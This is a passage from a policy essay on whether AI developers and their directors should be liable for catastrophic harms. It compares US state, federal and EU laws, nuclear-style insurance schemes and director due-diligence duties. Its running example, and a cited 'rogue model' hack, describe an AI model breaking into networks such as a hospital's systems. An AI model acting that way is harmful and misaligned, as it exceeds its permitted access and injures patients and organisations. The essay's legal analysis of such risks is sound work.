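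Both laws deal with catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hospital's $40 million loss is 4 percent of the $1 billion threshold.

Earlier drafts came closer to placing duties on individual executives. One draft of SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor later replaced the perjury penalty with civil penalties, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. An early version of New York's bill would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended Act instead requires them to describe their "internal governance practices".

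Legislators in both states also cut the maximum fines. California's was originally $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original maximums were ten times the current ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.001 percent of the cash Anthropic held in June.

These laws may affect directors more through Delaware's oversight duty than through the fines. California now requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and New York soon will. If a framework promised three more months of testing whenever a model broke into a network, directors who knowingly skipped those tests would be making the company break the law, which Delaware courts treat far more severely than a bad business decision. Any claim against the directors would still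 belong to the company, not to anyone the model had hurt.

### Europe's laws

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Montagnani and Passador (2026) note in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that the Act "does not directly regulate corporate boards". They expect it to affect directors indirectly, because a company can comply only if its board authorises and supervises the necessary work.

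The EU already imposes duties on boards in cybersecurity. Under its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, the managers of hospitals, power companies and other important organisations must approve and oversee security measures, and national law must allow managers to be held liable if their organisation fails to meet the security requirements. A European hospital's managers can therefore be personally liable for failing to prevent an AI model from breaking into its systems, but the AI Act imposes no matching duty on the directors of the company that developed the model.

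A revised Product Liability Directive will apply to new products in the EU from December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the evidence is too technical, a court may presume the defect or the causal link.

This could greatly benefit the patient who suffered brain damage but not the hospital, because the directive compensates only human beings, and covers corrupted data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes. The directive makes the manufacturer and certain other businesses, such as importers, liable, but not their directors.

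### What Congress is considering

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. The bill would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care over a system's design. It defines a "person" to include an individual, so a claimant might argue that a founder who designed a system was also its developer. That argument would be much harder to make against a director who only voted on the launch. Senator Hawley's office describes claims against companies in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

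The Hugging Face break-in prompted more bills. One would let the government shut down dangerous models, with penalties for developers of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" for developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a version in which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The company would have to satisfy an official, rather than an injured person as in tort law.

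Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that executives who knowingly put the public at risk should face legal consequences themselves, in addition to any penalties for their companies. Two bills would partly achieve this.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully directs a breach of the order could go to prison for up to ten years. This would clearly cover directors who voted to keep a banned model running, but not those who launched the model despite the memo, because the government had not yet issued an order. For most other breaches, such as failing to publish a framework, only the developer would face penalties.

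However, the bill would make it harder for a board to keep a warning to itself. The largest developers would have to hire an independent assessor, who would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. In return, assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits if a model they had examined caused a catastrophe. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements, but it would not override generally applicable laws, so ordinary tort claims would probably survive.

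The second bill, proposed by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Murphy says company heads would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time" (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Prosecutors would presumably still have to connect a particular executive to the company's offence.

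This bill might help the hospital more than any of the others. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which already lets victims sue for the cost of restoring data and for revenue lost while a system is down. Those losses are what make the hospital's tort claim difficult. But the existing law rules out claims for negligent software design, so Congress would have to make clear that this exception does not protect AI developers.

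| Law or bill | Who owes the duty? | Who could enforce it? | What might reach a director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers | Attorney general, and whistleblowers over retaliation | Nothing specific |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers | Attorney general | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers and deployers | Regulators | Nothing specific |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and certain other businesses | Injured people | Nothing specific |
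| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers | Claimants | Perhaps a claim against a founder who designed the system |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers | Federal and some state attorneys general | Prison for directing a breach of an emergency order |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Prosecutors, attorneys general and perhaps victims | Prison, if the offence extends to executives |

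The federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. (Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one enacted law in August, and it deals with intimate images.)

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI backed the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. If the immunity covered only developers and not their directors, careless directors might be easier to sue than their company.

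### Make the company pay and protect everyone else

Trout wants AI law to be modelled on nuclear law. A developer would be liable without proof of fault for a "critical AI occurrence", meaning an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap the developer's liability, require the developer to carry insurance, and bar victims from suing anyone else.

Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose four developers estimate the chance of a disaster at 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent, and the true figure is 2.5 percent. The developer that estimates 1 percent will spend the least on safety and may well launch first. If it has to buy insurance at a price based on 2.5 percent or more, its optimism saves it less money.

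Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, advise them and pay for safety research. Insurers often avoid this because competitors benefit from their research and customers resent the advice. But AI insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would have little competition. Developers who resented the advice could not go without insurance. American nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect plants.

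The cap is harder to set. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would make companies cut back their activities rather than take more care. This is plausible, since if $200 billion would already ruin a company, the threat of losing $400 billion adds little deterrence.

Channelling would protect the directors whom a personal duty is meant to reach. The patient would lose the claim against directors that California law may now allow. Trout defends exclusivity on the grounds that it reduces litigation and makes the best use of scarce insurance. The insurance argument is weak for directors. If the developer needed $10 billion of cover, a separate $300 million policy for its board would add only 3 percent. Excluding thousands of customers and suppliers from liability saves far more insurance.

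The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills. One declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other would let victims sue developers, distributors and deployers together, and would void contracts that push a developer's liability onto smaller businesses (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Under the second bill, the hospital could also sue the haulage firm, which Trout's rule would exempt from liability. Neither bill requires a separate duty for directors.

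In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence to strict liability because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. But Ramakrishnan would strengthen negligence law so that if a model caused purely financial harm by behaving much like a criminal, the victim could sue and a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness. A model that breaks into a hospital's network fits this description almost perfectly. A jury could infer carelessness from the break-in but would still not know which director had been careless.

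### Reactors, rockets and open-weight models

Governments know where their reactors are because each one needs a licence. They could keep a list of frontier developers in a similar way. New York's Act forbids large developers to operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. But these filings mainly identify the company, its owners and its contacts for officials, and they are not safety approvals. New York's list of required contents does not mention directors.

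Nuclear accidents are also fairly easy to recognise. Investigators can measure radiation and often trace it, and an operator can't hide a damaged reactor for long. But a hospital whose records are corrupted may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone whose it was, and the developer may have the only useful logs. Trout's definition would also cover near misses, so someone would have to decide which failures could easily have become catastrophes.

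Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but they had just as little on reactor accidents in 1957. Trout argues that they can study how a disaster might happen instead of counting past ones. This worked for reactors, but a reactor design can stay in use for decades, while AI models change every few months. A single flaw in a model can also affect every customer at once.

The American nuclear pool would be harder to copy because its $15.75 billion would come from the owners of 95 reactors, whereas Ramakrishnan names five leading AI companies. Each of the five would have to contribute $3.15 billion to raise the same amount, and the one that had caused the disaster might be bankrupt.

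Channelling makes sense at a nuclear plant partly because the operator controls what happens there. With AI, control is divided between the developer, which trains the model, and the haulage firm, which decides which systems to connect it to. According to research Trout cites, developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and users can do less as models become more autonomous. But it would be strange for the haulage firm to pay nothing if it had switched off restrictions that a careful developer put on the model.

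This problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A nuclear operator can shut down its reactor, and a company that runs its own model can block a user, but the developer of an open-weight model can't shut it down or block users once people have copied it. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions, but that wouldn't delete them from thousands of private computers. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. Removing the safeguards is a substantial change, but developers can easily foresee it.

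Many developers will also be abroad. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to register an American agent before offering a system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A claimant could then serve a lawsuit on the agent, but might still find no assets to collect.

A rocket launch is a better comparison for open-weight models than a reactor, because neither a launched rocket nor released weights can be recalled. That strengthens the case for a duty on the people who approve the release, since the board may only be able to take precautions beforehand.

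### What could the law ask of directors?

One option is to make directors' existing duty stricter. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) proposed this for the largest banks. The usual leniency towards directors who take business risks is based on the assumption that shareholders can spread their money across many companies. But the failure of a very large bank damages the rest of the economy, including the other companies its shareholders own. An investor might gain $1,000 from a bank's gamble and lose $5,000 on their other investments. Armour and Gordon therefore argued that directors of such banks should have less protection when they take excessive risks.

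The argument applies quite well to AI. A pension fund that owns shares in a developer probably also owns shares in hospitals, insurers and retailers that the developer's model could damage. But this reform would protect outsiders only when their interests happened to match those of diversified shareholders. The patient would still have no claim, and a disaster that killed people without lowering share prices would count for little.

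Petrin would put the main duty on the company instead. Some American courts have combined what several employees know and treated it as the company's knowledge. If one engineer knows that a model can break into networks, and another knows that the haulage firm will connect it to hospitals, those courts would treat the company as knowing both. Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because AI's dangers vary so much between uses, but accepts it for some narrow uses.

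In Petrin's account, managers would still act as stewards who make sure the company has suitable systems, processes and controls. If courts judged them personally at all, it would be on that stewardship rather than on their individual decisions.

That closely resembles the due diligence duty New Zealand imposes for work safety. A version for frontier AI could require directors and senior officers to learn what their models can do, check that the safety team has enough staff and computing power, ensure that its warnings reach the board, and confirm that the company has acted on them. The directors who launched despite the memo would have met the first requirement but probably not the last.

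Britain has tried something similar with bankers. Since 2016 each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In April 2018, TSB moved the accounts of about 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. The data moved successfully, but the system failed and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a crucial contractor was ready.

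This is a useful model for an AI launch. Customers got their money from the bank, which could afford to pay, and did not have to prove anything about Abarca. The regulator then examined what he had done before the launch. Trout's proposal could work the same way if it limited channelling to compensation and left regulators free to fine or ban directors. Nuclear law already allows this, though regulators have made little use of it against boards.

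### Would it change what directors do?

Outside directors hardly ever pay damages themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner's *Outside Director Liability* (2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. After the frauds at their companies, former Enron directors paid about $13 million and former WorldCom directors about $25 million. But in most lawsuits insurance or the company covered everything, and directors had more to fear from lost time and damage to their reputations.

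The study is old and mainly concerns lawsuits by investors, not by injured people. It found that directors were most exposed when the company was insolvent and its insurance ran out, which might happen after an AI catastrophe. Still, a director who knows the history would not expect to lose personal assets, such as a house, in a lawsuit.

Studies of weaker liability suggest that liability affects conduct. In 2001 Nevada freed directors and officers from damages for almost everything except deliberate wrongdoing. Barzuza and Smith, in *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), found that Nevada companies were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts they later had to correct. Much of the difference was probably because companies that wanted lax rules chose Nevada, though there was some evidence that the law itself made reporting worse.

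*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found a clearer effect on outsiders. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so Akey and Appel could compare plants across regions. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they spent less on pollution controls. The study covers parent companies, not directors, but it is good evidence that people take less care when they no longer have to pay for harming outsiders.

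Evidence on officers' safety duties is thinner. In a 2016 review of workplace safety research, Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduced injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties had no effect on injuries. Those penalties mostly fell on employers. When a British bank regulator reviewed the senior managers' regime in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said it had improved people's behaviour, though firms may not be entirely frank with their own regulator about its rules.

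The size of the effect should depend on how much of the company a director owns. For the smaller developer whose model might damage 1,000 hospitals, a three-month delay lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point but costs the shareholders $100 million. An outside director with 0.1 percent of the shares loses $100,000. If the director would also lose $50 million in other assets in a lawsuit after the disaster, the delay reduces that expected loss by $500,000 (1 percent of $50 million), which is more than the $100,000 loss on the shares, so the director should now vote to delay.

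A founder with 10 percent of the shares and the same $50 million would lose $10 million from the delay and gain the same $500,000. Personal damages would hardly affect the founder's vote, though the founder probably has the most influence over the launch.

A fine imposed only after a disaster would be even weaker. If the maximum were $300,000, cutting the chance of paying it by one percentage point would be worth $3,000. But a due diligence duty applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. If a regulator had a 50 percent chance of discovering that the directors had ignored the memo, the expected fine would be $150,000, enough to change the outside director's vote. Regular inspections could therefore matter more than large penalties. Deterring the founder would still require a penalty that money can't easily offset, such as a ban from running an AI company or, for the worst conduct, prison.

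(Prison may be a weaker threat than it sounds. Britain has had an offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail since 2016, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and prosecutors do not appear to have used it.)

### The case against

A serious objection is that the duty could make directors too cautious, because they would face lawsuits from people harmed by a launch but not from people harmed by a delay. Suppose the model with the hacking problem would also help doctors save 100 lives a month. A three-month delay would mean 300 more deaths, but none of those patients' families would sue the board. President Trump has made the broader argument that new rules could hold back American technology.

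The best reply is that a duty to take reasonable steps isn't a duty to delay. The board could release the model to doctors while stopping it from connecting to outside networks. A regulator could also consider the benefits, as the FRONTIER Act would require when assessors decide whether a developer has reduced its risks enough. Under strict personal liability, neither the precautions nor the benefits would count. A director who had done everything right could still lose $50 million, and so would be much more tempted to block every launch.

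*Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that a reform in India making independent directors personally liable for corporate wrongdoing left people less willing to serve, especially at companies with greater legal risks. AI developers can afford to pay directors more to offset this, and losing directors who have too little time to read safety reports may do little harm. But if independent directors leave and the founders' friends stay, the board could become worse at challenging the founders.

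A statute could reduce this danger by expecting more of a chief executive than of a director who attends six board meetings a year, and by protecting directors who reasonably rely on qualified staff. It could also let companies and insurers pay a director's legal costs, so that careful directors would not have to spend heavily to defend themselves, while requiring directors who breach the duty to pay any penalty themselves.

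Directors may also respond to a due diligence duty mainly by producing documents. Montagnani and Passador borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" for supervision that exists mostly on paper, and warn that the EU AI Act could encourage it. Companies that face lawsuits may instead be tempted to write less down. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, even though society depends on them to find those dangers. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

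Independent assessors would help with both problems, provided they tested the models rather than just reading the files. If the government receives the same warning as the board, directors gain nothing by refusing to ask for it, and they can't use detailed minutes to justify ignoring it.

The hardest part of the new duty to justify is a right for outsiders to sue directors. It would add little to the 1,000 hospitals' compensation and would probably do the most to deter independent directors. The argument for it is that regulators can be timid, and both states' penalties for breaking their AI laws are tiny for large developers. A compromise would be to let injured people sue directors only for a serious breach of the duty, and only for losses that the company and its insurers could not pay. Regulators could then still act against directors of solvent developers, but victims could not sue them,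 and most of Trout's scheme could survive.
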